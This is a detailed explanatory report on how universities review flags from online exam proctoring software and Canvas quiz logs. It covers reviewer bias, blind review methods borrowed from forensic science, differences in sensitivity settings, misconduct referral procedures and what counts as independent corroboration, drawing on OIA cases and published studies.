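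Either account would explain the four minutes. The officers could have tested them by checking what staff had told the class, asking for the student's drafts, looking at when they were saved and comparing them with the submitted answers. OIA found that the officers had not adequately explored the student's explanation and had not asked important questions.

Instead, they made the student take a mock exam on the spot. This was a poor test of the explanation, because a student who had relied on prepared text would not have had it there. The tone of the meeting greatly upset the student, and the tutor ended it. Afterwards the student sought emergency medical help because of suicidal thoughts.

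The officers decided that the student had seen the questions in advance. They imposed a heavier penalty than other students had received, and later said this was because the student had not "confessed". Under that rule, an innocent student who tells the truth fares worse than a guilty one who admits to cheating.

The institution rejected the student's appeal. The student also complained about the officers' conduct, which the student believed was racist, noting that white students had received lesser penalties. The institution initially found no evidence of racism, but it had concerns about how the officers had done their job and recommended training. It upheld parts of the complaint without apologising, and did not consider whether the officers' conduct cast doubt on the finding of misconduct against the student.

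The OIA upheld the student's complaint. The officers had received no training and had not followed the correct stages of the process. They had questioned the student very persistently and tested the student's academic ability without relevant expertise. The OIA recommended that a senior member of staff apologize, and that the institution pay £6,000 in compensation for severe distress and remove all reference to the finding from the student's record. It also told the institution to review its misconduct and dignity procedures.

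The decision concerned how the institution had handled the case and did not establish that the student was innocent. The OIA also did not attribute the officers' behaviour to confirmation bias, and lack of training could explain much of it. The penalty for not confessing is the clearest sign that the officers had stopped considering innocence. There is less reason to suspect automation bias, since the log recorded a time and contained no judgement for them to defer to. The time looked incriminating because of the classmates' admissions.

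Another case OIA published that month, CS022304, expanded during the investigation. Two students suspected of sharing answers said they had studied together and memorised the material. The investigator thought it unlikely that they could have memorised so much. Both disclosed that they had had access to a phone during the exam, and the institution added a charge of cheating, though both denied using the phones to cheat. They had to repeat the year with capped marks.

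On appeal, the students offered evidence that they could memorise long texts, a practice they said was part of their faith and educational tradition. The institution rejected the appeals. OIA upheld the students' complaint because they had raised valid grounds for appeal and the investigator had no power to impose that penalty. It recommended that the institution offer to reconsider the appeals. Felicity Mitchell, the head of OIA, said when announcing the new summaries that students must have "a proper opportunity to respond to the case against them".

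### Watching the session before seeing the score

Forensic scientists have developed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, in which an examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's sample. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on this approach partly because an official review had identified circular reasoning in the Madrid error. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that leaves out irrelevant information and puts the rest in order, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

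For an exam recording, the procedure could work like this:

1. A colleague who will not judge the case hides the suspicion score, the flags and any record of earlier accusations. The reviewer receives the exam's rules and the student's accommodations, because both affect what the video means.
2. The reviewer watches the recording and writes down what it shows, such as "looks down for six seconds, desk not visible", without yet interpreting it.
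3. The reviewer records whether the session shows a breach of the rules or evidence of cheating, and how confident they are.
4. The colleague reveals the flags and the activity log, and then the score.
5. The reviewer notes any change of mind and the specific evidence that caused it.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of judging a case before seeing the software's assessment. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge three fictional criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system that was wrong about one case. On that case, 66 percent of the people who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 37 percent of those who had already seen the AI's assessment.

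The benefit did not last once participants saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify it. At that step, 43 percent of those who had judged first gave the right answer, compared with 34 percent of the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a second experiment with 260 people, the benefit also disappeared once participants saw the wrong assessment.

A university may therefore gain little from hiding the score if reviewers can freely revise their judgment. It would do better to keep the first judgment on file and have someone else review any change that goes against the student. Agudo and colleagues similarly suggest that an outside auditor or a committee should settle disagreements between the person and the AI.

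People who judge a case before seeing the AI's assessment may also miss some cheating. On the two cases the AI got right, 35 percent of those who judged first were correct both times, compared with 63 percent of those who saw the AI's assessment first. The larger experiment found no significant difference of this kind.

Some forensic scientists argue that context makes examiners more accurate, so hiding it wastes information. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports this argument and a reply by Bill Thompson. His *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* models how the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise sharply when irrelevant information makes an examiner accept weaker evidence.

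Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 exam sessions involve cheating, and a cautious reviewer would uphold flags on 30 percent of the cheating sessions and 2 percent of the honest ones. The reviewer would then accuse 15 cheaters and 19 honest students. If the reviewer lowers their threshold for upholding a flag without getting better at telling cheaters from honest students, those rates might rise to 60 and 10 percent. The reviewer would then catch 15 more cheaters and wrongly accuse 76 more honest students.

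The main drawback of hiding the flags is that review takes longer, because the reviewer can't jump to the marked moments. Watching a 60-minute exam at double speed takes half an hour, so 20 sessions would take ten hours, compared with 72 minutes at ProctorU's estimate of 3.6 minutes each. A faster option is for the colleague to prepare short, unlabelled clips, some from the flagged moments and some from elsewhere in the same exam. The unflagged clips would also show the reviewer how the student normally behaves.

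### Mixing in unflagged sessions

Hiding the score helps less if the reviewer knows that every session in the pile was flagged. The colleague can mix in unflagged sessions from the same exam and have the reviewer judge them all in the same way, without seeing any flags. If the reviewer finds the glances equally suspicious in both groups, the glances are poor evidence against the flagged students. This method differs from planting alerts, which adds false flags to clean sessions.

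The forensic equivalent is an evidence lineup, in which the examiner compares the crime-scene print with the suspect's print and several fillers, which are prints from people known to be innocent. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 347 undergraduates saw the suspect's print either alone or among three fillers. The lineup reduced false matches to innocent suspects from 35.7 to 13.2 percent and correct matches to guilty suspects from 67.7 to 38.5 percent. A match to the suspect became better evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2.9 instead of 1.9.

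However, the lineup did not make participants more cautious. When none of the prints matched, 73 percent of those with a lineup picked one anyway, about twice the rate in the other group. The lineup protected innocent suspects largely because most of the mistaken matches were to fillers. Participants with a lineup were also more overconfident in their matches, even though the researchers told them whenever they had picked a filler. In a second experiment, forensic science students were also more overconfident when they used a lineup.

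In *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions*, 43 experienced examiners made fewer correct identifications with lineups and more often called the evidence inconclusive. Their errors were rare, but the lineups occasionally exposed one that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

Mixing in exam sessions would not protect students in quite the same way. A reviewer judges each recording separately, so a mistake about one student does not spare another. The added sessions may also contain cheating that the software missed, so the university would have to decide beforehand what to do if a reviewer found a phone in one of them.

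Adding two unflagged sessions for each flagged one triples the work. Even at ProctorU's pace, reviewing 20 flagged sessions this way would take 3.6 hours instead of 72 minutes. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* suggests a way to save time. In its experiments with novices, lineups neutralised the effect of background information, even when used only for a second person's check of the decision. If the first reviewer wanted to refer three students, a second reviewer could judge those three sessions mixed with six others, which would take about half an hour.

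### Innocent explanations and a separate decision-maker

Before contacting a student, the reviewer can write down at least two innocent explanations for what they saw, with the evidence that would support or rule out each one. In the four-minute case, "pasted in answers prepared beforehand" would have led to a request for the drafts. The experiments above did not test this step. It takes only a few minutes per case, but a reviewer who is already convinced may list weak explanations just to dismiss them. A colleague who hasn't seen the score could write the list instead.

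The investigator can also hand the decision to someone else. This is of limited use if the second person starts by reading the first one's conclusion, as happened when experts confirmed the FBI's Madrid match. Stewart and Kukucka recommend blind verification, in which a qualified colleague judges the evidence without knowing the original verdict. For an exam, the second person would watch the recording and write down a judgment before reading the referral. The instructor would supply the exam rules but not their opinion of the student.

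A second full review takes about as long as the first. Otago estimated two to three hours per case, so repeating the review for its 13 ExamSoft investigations would have taken another 26 to 39 hours. The second reviewer would also have to decide before the instructor sets a penalty, but in the Broward case the zero came with the first email.

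## Why do reviewers disagree about the same recording?

Reviewers may disagree about the same exam recording because they chose different software settings, so one sees many red marks on the timeline and the other sees almost none. One may also want stronger evidence than the other before upholding a flag. Or one may know that a certain log entry can have innocent causes, while the other takes it as proof of cheating.

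### Sensitivity settings

Respondus' *Understanding Proctoring Results* describes three sensitivity levels in Respondus Monitor. The instructor's choice changes both the flags and the Review Priority score.

| Level | Effect on the flags | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Adds a "Partially Missing" flag when the student's eyes or part of the face leave the picture | Exams without books, calculators or scratch paper |
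| Standard (the default) | Assumes a front camera and a student who mostly faces the screen | Typical exams |
| Relaxed | Depends less on detecting a face and more on whether the student is somewhere in the picture | Open-book exams, or exams that students work out on paper |

Suppose two instructors give the same statistics quiz to different classes, and a student in each class keeps leaning over a sheet of paper, so the camera loses sight of their eyes. The instructor who uses the Strict setting may see a dozen "Partially Missing" flags. The one who uses Relaxed may see none, because the software still detects that somebody is there. The first student could then be near the top of their class's list and the second near the bottom of theirs, although they did the same thing. An outsider can't work out how far apart they would be without Respondus's weights.

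The instructor can also change the level after the exam, and the scores and rankings update immediately. Respondus calls this one of the best aspects of the feature. In *Sensitivity Levels for Respondus Monitor Proctoring Results* (2024), Grand Valley State University tells instructors to select the level once students have finished. Changing it afterward helps an instructor who forgot that an open-book exam needed the Relaxed setting. But an instructor who already suspects a student can switch to Strict and get more flags from the same video. The extra flags would look like new evidence, even though the student did nothing more. An instructor could guard against this by choosing the level before the exam and recording any later change and the reason for it.

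Two students can get different results even at the same level. Respondus says face detection is less reliable when a student wears a baseball cap or reflective glasses, puts their hands on their face, or pushes the laptop screen back until the camera shows only the top of their head.

Some instructors have struggled to find settings that suit their exams. In *Technology Evaluation Report*, Englund (2018) interviewed four instructors who were trying Proctorio at the University of British Columbia. The software often reported very high suspicion levels, sometimes for most of a class. "It actually gave me a fright the first time," one instructor said, but the recordings showed only people shifting in their chairs. None of the four found any cheating. By contrast, the default settings in the Twente experiment missed the students who cheated.

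Some of the British Columbia instructors lowered the sensitivity after the exam to reduce false alarms, but struggled to keep the flags they wanted. One hoped to identify students who left the camera's view to go to the bathroom. This might have triggered flags for head and eye movement, but the instructor had turned those flags down because the exams were open-book. Englund suggested that Proctorio describe a session as having a certain number of moments to review under the current settings, which would sound less like an accusation.

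### Lenient and strict reviewers

Reviewers still differ when they use the same software and follow the same rules. Belzak, Lockwood and Attali (2024), in *Measuring Variability in Proctor Decision Making on High-Stakes Assessments*, tracked the decisions of proctors on the Duolingo English Test over time. They found systematic, "trait-like" differences between proctors, ranging from lenient to strict. Much of the disagreement was therefore not random, since some proctors were consistently more ready than others to find that a test taker had broken the rules.

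Duolingo describes the variation among proctors as small to moderate, similar to that among emergency nurses judging how ill a patient is. Proctors agreed more often about plagiarism, which the company classes as cheating, than about looking away excessively, which it classes as breaking the rules. Test takers don't receive a certified score after either finding, but only cheating leads to suspension from the test.

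Some of the higher agreement about plagiarism could be due to chance, depending on how common each verdict is. If two proctors each marked a random 20 percent of sessions as rule-breaking, they would agree about 68 percent of the time. If they each marked a random 5 percent as cheating, they would agree about 90 percent of the time, because both would nearly always answer "no". Still, it makes sense that proctors agree more about copied text, which they can compare with its source, than about a glance at something off camera.

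A stable difference in strictness can matter a great deal to a student. Take the invented class from earlier, in which the software flagged 30 cheaters and 95 honest students. Suppose two reviewers are equally good at telling the groups apart, with a d′ of 1.5, but have different decision thresholds:

| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged cheaters upheld | 44% | 75% |
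| Share of flagged honest students upheld | 5% | 20% |
| Cheaters upheld | 13 | 22 |
| Honest students upheld | 5 | 19 |

The strict reviewer catches nine more cheaters than the lenient one but also wrongly upholds 14 more flags. The two are equally skilled, but the strict reviewer is four times as likely to uphold a flag against an honest student.

Proctors on the Duolingo test became more consistent during the study. By one measure, the variation in their decisions about looking away fell by more than half. Duolingo gives three likely reasons: it retrained proctors whose decisions were unusual, introduced more automated tools, and investigated any month when the variation rose. All three happened in the same period, so the study can't separate their effects. Some proctors may also have become more consistent as they gained experience.

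Agreement can also increase without accuracy increasing. Duolingo reports that about 90 percent of proctors agreed with its plagiarism detector when it identified plagiarism. They may have agreed because the detector was right, but proctors who deferred to it would agree just as often when it was wrong. Duolingo's proctors did accept many of the planted false alerts.

Examiners who grade students' work also vary in strictness. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews more than a century of evidence, beginning with studies from 1912 and 1913 in which teachers' marks for the same exam paper differed by dozens of points. In the clinical exams for a British medical qualification, examiner strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. Training reduces such differences but does not eliminate them. In another study, 28 graders of programming work shared a rubric but showed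 almost no agreement, and were inconsistent even when they regraded the same work. Such inconsistency in a reviewer adds random error, which correcting for strictness cannot remove.

### Reviewers and test takers of different nationalities

A proctor may also be stricter with some test takers than with others. In *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025) examined whether the gender, age or nationality of proctors and test takers affected findings of rule violations. They found no effect of gender or age, but nationality appeared to matter. Proctors were less likely to report violations by test takers of similar nationality to their own than violations by others.

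This is better evidence of bias than a difference in rates between test takers' nationalities would be. Even if test takers from one country broke the rules more often, that would not explain why the rate depends on where the proctor comes from, unless the company sent different kinds of sessions to different proctors.

Even if every proctor were equally biased, some test takers would be affected more than others. Belzak and colleagues report that 46 percent of Duolingo's proctors come from the Americas, 24 percent from Europe and 13 percent from Asia, while Chinese and Indian test takers are among the largest groups. A Chinese test taker is therefore more likely than an American one to be judged as an outsider.

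Belzak, Burstein and von Davier also found tentative evidence that decisions based on AI signals were less prone to this bias than decisions based on human evaluation alone. This may be because a specific signal gives proctors something definite to check, or because the software raises signals mainly in clearer cases, where even a biased proctor has little room to disagree. They call for more research before anyone relies on the finding.

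Attaching an AI signal to a session doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Proctors using the original guidelines rejected 68 percent of the planted false alerts about Western test takers but only 18 percent of those about Chinese test takers. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and the figures don't show whether the proctors' own nationality made a difference.

### Calibration and double review

Calibration means getting reviewers to apply the same standard. Instructors in a university department could separately judge the same recordings, compare their verdicts and work out why they differed. If two of them disagreed about a student who looked down twelve times, the department could write a rule for that situation. Fifteen recordings would take each instructor about 54 minutes at ProctorU's estimate of 3.6 minutes per session, plus discussion time.

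Having reviewers judge the same recordings matters because ordinary caseloads are hard to compare. An instructor who upholds more flags than colleagues may be stricter or may teach a class with more cheating. Instructors also usually review too few flags to estimate their rates precisely. One who upholds four of 20 flags could have a long-run rate anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent. Duolingo can compare its proctors each month because reviewing tests is their job, but many instructors would need years to review as many sessions.

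The set should include some staged exams, as in an audit. Without them, a department could train all its reviewers to make the same mistake, such as believing that an honest student rarely looks down.

In double review, two people judge the same recording. Duolingo has multiple proctors judge each test taker, and says the proctors are anonymous to each other and to the test taker. If a flag stands only when both reviewers uphold it, the result depends on why they disagree. Suppose the lenient and strict reviewers in the table read the evidence identically but have different thresholds for upholding a flag. The strict reviewer would then uphold every flag that the lenient one does, so the pair would uphold the same flags as the lenient reviewer alone, which is 44 percent for cheaters and 5 percent for honest students. If their judgments were instead independent, the pair would uphold 33 percent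 for cheaters and 1 percent for honest students.

If two reviewers were equally strict and read the evidence the same way, a second review would add nothing, and an honest student's risk would remain at 20 percent. Real reviewers would probably fall between these extremes. Double review works best after calibration has addressed the reviewers' shared habits, because each reviewer can then catch the other's occasional lapses.

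Giving a second review to only some cases creates another inequality. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency*, on test scoring, argues that settling disagreements with an extra reviewer makes scoring less fair if only some responses get a second review at all. The same problem can arise in proctoring. Examity's *Flag System* describes a team that audits each exam after a proctor has flagged it and can edit or add flags, but exams on the company's "Automated Standard" service don't get this audit. A student's chance of having a mistake corrected then depends on which service the school bought.

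A university may still double-check only the flags that a reviewer has upheld. That protects students from false accusations with less work than reviewing everything twice, but it doesn't recheck the cases a lenient reviewer has closed. Central review, which Iowa once used by default, would also reduce differences between courses, because fewer people would make all the decisions. If those people were too strict, though, every course would be affected.

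### What reviewers know about the software

Some disagreements come from differences in reviewers' technical knowledge and have little to do with strictness. Coghlan and colleagues note that certain events are fairly easy to assess, such as another person taking the student's place. Others require some knowledge of how the software or the computer works.

The Canvas quiz log is a good example. An instructor who sees "stopped viewing the Canvas quiz-taking page" may naturally assume that the student chose to look at something else. Chico State's *Interpreting the "Stopped Viewing the Quiz Page" Event in Canvas* (2024) lists seven innocent causes:

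- a notification from the operating system, such as a software update alert
- a change of volume or music track
- an automatic logout prompt from another site, such as the student's bank
- a pop-up from a screen reader, speech-to-text program or other assistive software
- a frozen quiz page, which the student tries to fix by refreshing it or checking settings
- an accidental click outside the window, or a key such as Alt or the Windows key
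- a low-battery warning

In most of these events, the student did not decide to leave the quiz, so an instructor who treats them as the student's actions is mistaken. The number of entries can also be misleading, because a student who uses assistive software might generate one each time a window pops up. An instructor who ranks the class by number of entries could then put a disabled student at the top.

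The length of an absence helps only a little in working out why a student was away. A notification might explain two seconds, but not four minutes. A frozen page could explain four minutes, and a page can freeze during a hard question, when an absence would look most suspicious. An instructor who knows this can ask the student what happened before drawing a conclusion and check whether classmates' logs show interruptions at the same time, while one who doesn't may see no reason to ask. Chico State advises instructors to find "substantial additional evidence" before concluding that a student was dishonest.

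It is unclear how many reviewers lack this kind of knowledge. For *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023), Balash, Korkes and colleagues emailed all 3,460 people who had taught at George Washington University in the 2020–21 academic year. Only 125 completed the survey, and 26 of these had used online proctoring. When asked how the tools work, 32 of the 125 said they didn't know, and another 19 mentioned that the tools record and flag unusual events. One of those 19 gave "looking down at table" as an example of suspicious activity.

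The question went to the whole sample, most of whom had never used the tools and had little reason to understand them, so the 32 should not be read as a quarter of all reviewers. Balash and colleagues also warn that respondents may have exaggerated their knowledge, and that people with strong views may have been more likely to take part. A survey of only proctoring users would be more useful, particularly if it tested whether they could interpret flags correctly instead of asking how well they understood them.

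Of the 26 users, 11 agreed that proctoring reduced cheating, 11 disagreed and four were neutral. Nine thought the tools caught at least half of all cheating, while 16 thought they caught less than half. Instructors who expect the software to catch most cheating may treat unflagged sessions as clean, while those who expect little from it may not open the flagged ones. One instructor at the medical school stopped using the camera halfway through, partly because students had become so anxious that they sent emails "to explain any movement they made".

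Universities often leave instructors to learn proctoring tools on their own. Training in Proctorio is available to instructors at Chico State, but the university's August 2026 guidance does not require it. Under the same guidance, instructors should understand the product's settings, its accessibility issues, what students experience during the test, and how to interpret the results before using it. At Duolingo, by comparison, all proctors train for several weeks, including one-to-one work with a senior proctor, before they review tests independently.

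Few universities could ask instructors to train for several weeks, but a short session on the seven causes above would address a specific gap in knowledge, which is probably easier to fix than a biased habit of judgment. At Boulder, where each instructor sets the monitoring sensitivity, the Faculty Assembly found varying levels of proficiency and called for "sufficient and consistent training". Training would also help the staff who handle cases later, since the investigators in the four-minute exam case had received none. In a passage quoted by the blog TOEFL Resources, Belzak, Lockwood and Attali argue that untrained proctors with incomplete information are more easily influenced by "extraneous factors".

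### Whether the instructor reports the case

Two instructors can agree that a student cheated, but only one of them may report it. Research on this covers academic misconduct in general, including plagiarism, not just proctored exams. Groisser (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors*, studied the University of Maryland, which requires faculty to report every suspicion. Faculty still responded inconsistently, for reasons that were hard to discern, though people's views of whether the disciplinary process was fair and effective influenced their willingness to use it.

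Groisser cites a 2006 survey at 11 Canadian institutions in which 98 percent of faculty said they would act on major cheating, but only 53 percent said they would report it formally. Forty-six percent admitted they had ignored an incident. In Wichita State University's more recent *Faculty Satisfaction Survey Results*, 53.3 percent of respondents had reported a case to the conduct office, and 28.1 percent had encountered one without referring it. Nearly 92 percent knew about the policy, so ignorance of it can't be the main reason cases go unreported.

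Sacramento State's *Academic Misconduct Reporting Assessment* (2024) found that 84 percent of the 67 faculty who answered a 2023 survey had filed a misconduct report at some point. The conduct office ran the survey, so faculty who had dealt with it may have been more likely to reply. Only six respondents who had encountered dishonesty without reporting it answered the follow-up questions. Three of them didn't know that reporting was mandatory, and only one knew where to find the form. Their reasons for not reporting included lack of time, doubt that they could prove the case, and a student's agreement to resubmit the work.

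*Addressing Faculty Barriers to Navigating Academic Integrity Violations* (Scurr and Mangahis, 2025) reports that time was also the biggest barrier for nearly 1,000 faculty at an Ontario college. It most affected non-full-time staff, who aren't paid for the extra hours. New teachers feared having their teaching questioned or damaging their relationships with students. Those with over ten years' experience were more likely to think that the college didn't take integrity seriously. A student's risk of referral may therefore depend partly on the instructor's contract and length of service.

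At the university in *Culture of integrity*, only a handful of faculty across all departments had historically reported cases. The university ran workshops and published instructional videos, and the number of faculty who filed reports rose by 18.18 percent from 2018 to 2019 and by 246.15 percent the year after. Those percentages would fit an increase from 11 people to 13 and then to 45. The second rise coincided with the pandemic, so the training may not explain all of it.

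Differences between instructors multiply across the stages of review. Suppose one instructor is twice as likely as another to open a flagged session, twice as likely to uphold the flag after opening it, and twice as likely to refer the student after upholding it. A student who does the same thing in both instructors' courses is then eight times as likely to be referred by the first. None of the three differences is extreme, and neither instructor would see the combined gap without comparing figures.

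### The case for instructor discretion

Eliminating these differences completely would cause other problems. Instructors need to be able to choose the settings, because open-book and closed-book exams require different flags. They may also know that a student is new to university work. One Sacramento State respondent, who often taught first-year students, wanted them to "make mistakes in their writing in a safe space" and rarely reported them unless the problem appeared in the final portfolio. Sending every misplaced quotation mark to a conduct office would take time the office needs for serious cases.

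A private conversation can also resolve a flag quickly. Faculty in Boulder said that when they showed students the Proctorio evidence, the students either offered a plausible explanation or admitted to cheating. Only cases in which students deny cheating reach the university's honor board, so the board's cases are harder on average than the ones instructors see. This may help explain why its members were uncomfortable deciding guilt on Proctorio data alone.

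But an instructor who settles a case privately can't tell whether the student has done the same thing in other courses. Several Sacramento State respondents supported reporting for this reason. One would have preferred to be lenient but thought it risky because "we would never know" about a pattern. A Canadian faculty member in *Recommendations for a balanced approach to supporting academic integrity* complained that many tutors ignored the policy because they found it easier "to assign their own consequences". Private settlements can also harm honest students, because a student who accepts a lower mark to avoid a formal charge may never get an independent review of a doubtful flag.

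Algonquin College's *Faculty Supports* gives instructors written criteria and two ways to report a case. The formal report is for cases in which the student gained or sought a significant unfair advantage, a lack of skill or knowledge is an unlikely explanation, and the assessment counts for more than 10 percent of the final grade. The "Quick Report" treats limited cases of misunderstanding, inexperience or error as learning opportunities. Instructors still judge how serious a case is, but both options create a report.

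Criteria like these can make referrals more consistent once instructors agree on what happened. They are less useful when instructors disagree about whether a student was reading notes or looking down to think. Having instructors review the same recordings and compare their judgments would address that disagreement more directly.

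## What must an institution have before it refers a student?

An instructor who upholds a flag still has to decide whether the evidence is enough for a referral. Universities address this in help pages, which offer advice that instructors can usually ignore without consequences, and in misconduct procedures, which are binding. A student may be able to have a decision overturned if staff did not follow the procedures.

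Advice is more common than formal procedures. Examples include Chico State's guidance on Proctorio, Chapman University's *Canvas Quiz Logs*, the University System of New Hampshire's *Canvas (myCourses): Using Course Data for Academic Integrity Concerns*, and a teaching resource from the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Southern Utah University's *Process Checklist for Suspected Academic Misconduct* and the University of Arkansas' *Academic Integrity Process* describe formal procedures.

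| Institution | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chico State | Staff should not rely on a flag alone when making a determination | Help page |
| Chapman | Quiz logs should not be the primary evidence, though they can support a case | Recommendation from the integrity committee |
| New Hampshire | Course data alone cannot imply or confirm dishonesty | Help page |
| Wisconsin–Milwaukee | Canvas data alone cannot support an allegation | Teaching resource |
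| Southern Utah | Instructors must prove the case and explain how any detection software works | Steps for applying a binding policy |
| Arkansas | An associate dean must find the evidence sufficient before the case goes further | Official procedure |

These rules apply at different stages. Chico State's rule covers the determination, so an instructor could arguably follow it and still refer a student because of one flag, leaving the conduct office to look for more evidence. Milwaukee's rule covers the allegation, so the instructor needs other evidence before referring a student. Chapman lets instructors use a log to support a case based on other evidence, and asks those considering this to contact the integrity committee for guidance.

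Milwaukee's instructors must also follow Chapter UWS 14, Wisconsin's binding code, which entitles the student to a discussion but has no rule about logs or flags. An instructor who ignores a teaching resource does not breach the code, so a student accused on the basis of a log alone would probably have to argue that the log did not meet the standard of proof.

Binding rules specific to proctoring flags are hard to find. Ohio State's misconduct committee comes close, since it does not use Honorlock's AI flags as evidence of cheating. Southern Utah's checklist requires an explanation of software that detects "Falsification or Plagiarism", but it isn't obvious that software that flags a student for looking away detects either. Under the same checklist, instructors are to be impartial at the first meeting, listen to the student's explanation, and then decide whether misconduct is more likely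 than not.

Arkansas has a stronger check on the instructor. Its integrity office gathers any missing information and sends the report to an Academic Integrity Monitor, an associate dean who dismisses the case if the evidence is insufficient. The instructor may not issue a grade until the process ends, which prevents what happened at Broward, where the zero came with the accusation. However, the monitor's review is not blind, because it starts from someone else's report.

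The University of Michigan nursing school's 2020 procedure, which lists its steps as "recommendations", lets the first reviewer either record a violation or ask for "Faculty Review". A second person therefore checks the recording only if the first reviewer requests it, which a reviewer who is wrong but confident has no reason to do.

### Instructure's warning about quiz logs

Much of the universities' advice on quiz logs comes from Instructure. Chapman quotes the company's statement that the logs are not intended to "validate academic integrity or identify cheating". The University of Saskatchewan's *Understanding Canvas Quiz Logs* (2025) and Marks's *Viewing Canvas Student Quiz Logs* (2021), a guide for Florida Gulf Coast University, use nearly the same words. The agreement among these pages does not mean that each university tested the logs and reached the same conclusion.

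Instructure's guide recommends that instructors with concerns about cheating first contact the office that handles misconduct. The company gives the same warning about logs in *How do I use the Moderate page in New Quizzes?*, which covers its newer quiz tool. According to an answer on Instructure's community forum, an instructor can use a log to guide a conversation with the student, but the company does not recommend using it as evidence of cheating.

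Instructors may not see the current warning. A Tacoma Community College help page, last modified in 2019, reproduces an older version of Instructure's guide that doesn't include it. According to that version, Canvas could record that a student had stopped viewing the quiz if the student was inactive for more than 30 seconds. A student working out a calculation on paper could easily stay inactive that long.

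EFF reported that James Madison University lowered the grades of students whom Canvas had marked as "inactive" during an exam. The Dartmouth accusations relied on a different log, which recorded when students' devices accessed course materials. A device can be logged in to Canvas while its owner is doing something else, and Instructure warns in its technical documentation against using these access logs for "high-stakes analysis". Dartmouth retracted the allegations after the students had spent months fighting them.

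### What counts as independent corroboration

A good test of new evidence is whether the innocent explanation for the flag would also explain it. If a student looked down to think, that would explain a long pause in the activity log, but not a text message from a classmate with the answer to question 4.

**A visible phone or second person** can corroborate a flag for looking down, even though both come from the same recording, because thinking could explain why the student looked down but not why the phone or other person is there. But if the software raised the flag because it detected the phone, seeing the phone only confirms that the detection was correct.

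Matching errors are better evidence of copying than matching correct answers, which students who know the material will often have anyway. At Brown, study partners submitted essentially identical papers with identical errors, according to press reports that Topaz and Bahl cite. However, students who study together can learn the same mistake, and a match does not show who copied from whom.

The strength of a match as evidence also depends on how the instructor found it. If each honest student has a 2 percent chance of making a particular error, the chance that two specific students both make it independently is 1 in 2,500. But a class of 100 contains 4,950 pairs, so an instructor who compares every paper with every other should expect about two matching pairs even if nobody copied. The match is much stronger evidence if the instructor already had a reason to suspect those two students, such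 as a recording of one reading a question aloud to the other.

A message is strong evidence if it shows the student asking for or receiving an answer during the exam. Evidence that other students shared answers in a group chat is weaker. In the four-minute exam case, several students admitted getting information from a WhatsApp group, but their admissions did not show that the accused student was in it. The investigators needed a list of the group's members, or a message to or from the student.

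In an oral follow-up, an instructor can ask the student to explain how they reached an answer. A good explanation counts in the student's favour. If the student cannot explain a method they used throughout the exam, that is some evidence of cheating that does not depend on the video. It is rarely strong evidence, because students forget what they wrote and an accusation makes them nervous.

Southern Utah allows instructors to check what the student tells them, but not to ask the student to complete a similar task at this meeting to prove their innocence, because the burden of proof is on the instructor. This rule would have prohibited the improvised mock exam in the four-minute case. Instructors appear to be allowed to ask about work the student has already submitted. The Milwaukee resource suggests starting with broad questions, so the student can mention anything unusual that happened during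 the quiz.

A large gap between a student's marks at home and under supervision is evidence from the gradebook rather than the camera, but it doesn't prove cheating by itself, because honest students' marks can also fall. Topaz and Bahl cite a comparison of 648 students in two online courses, in which average exam scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower with webcam proctoring than in earlier, unproctored terms. The researchers thought the cameras had deterred cheating, but acknowledged that stress could account for part of the gap. A 15-point drop in one student's mark isn't enough to tell which explanation applies.

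Topaz and Bahl's analysis of the Brown class shows how easy it is to misread a more sophisticated statistic. They modeled the class as a mixture of two kinds of student. For the first kind, midterm and final scores are linked because both reflect the same ability, while for the second kind they are unrelated. The best fit put 96.5 percent of the weight on the second kind.

Topaz and Bahl reject the conclusion that 96.5 percent of the class cheated. When they tested the model on simulated classes, it did not reliably estimate the true share of unlinked scores. A simpler model, with no link between the two scores for any student, fit the real data just as well.

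The scores are also missing for the 27 students who dropped the course or skipped the final after the professor announced that he would supervise it. About 22 of them had perfect midterms. This pattern looks suspicious, but an honest student with a perfect mark might also leave after learning that the professor could void the midterm and make the final worth 80 percent of the grade.

AI-text detectors, which estimate whether AI wrote a text, can give an instructor a second automated signal. Topaz and Bahl describe a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of essays by non-native English speakers but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. A 2026 comparison of four detectors found few false positives, but its researchers still advised against using detectors as the only evidence in high-stakes decisions.

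An AI-writing detector and a proctoring flag might both be wrong about the same student for the same reason. Someone writing in a second language may be flagged for looking away while searching for a word, then choose simple phrasing that the detector misclassifies as AI writing.

### Two signals with one cause

A rule that a flag must not be "the sole evidence" requires a second signal, but usually not one with a different cause. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's list of suspicious patterns includes a period of inactivity that coincides with several answers arriving at once. The same resource explains that a poor internet connection, together with Canvas's safeguards against lost work, can also make several answers arrive at once.

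Suppose a student's Wi-Fi fails for four minutes during a proctored quiz. The Canvas log shows no activity and then five answers with the same timestamp, and the proctoring software flags an interruption in the video. The instructor now has three signals from two products. A referral based on them would comply with a rule against referring students on a flag alone, even though the Wi-Fi failure caused all three signals.

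An instructor who assumes that a gap in the log and a video flag are unrelated can greatly underestimate how many honest students will have both. If connections fail in 4 percent of honest sessions, and each failure causes both signals, then 20 out of 500 honest students will have both. The instructor would multiply 4 percent by 4 percent and expect fewer than one.

A student's ability can have a similar effect. Milwaukee's list also includes finishing unusually quickly, getting questions right that most of the class got wrong, and doing well with little use of the course materials. A student who had studied the subject before might do all three.

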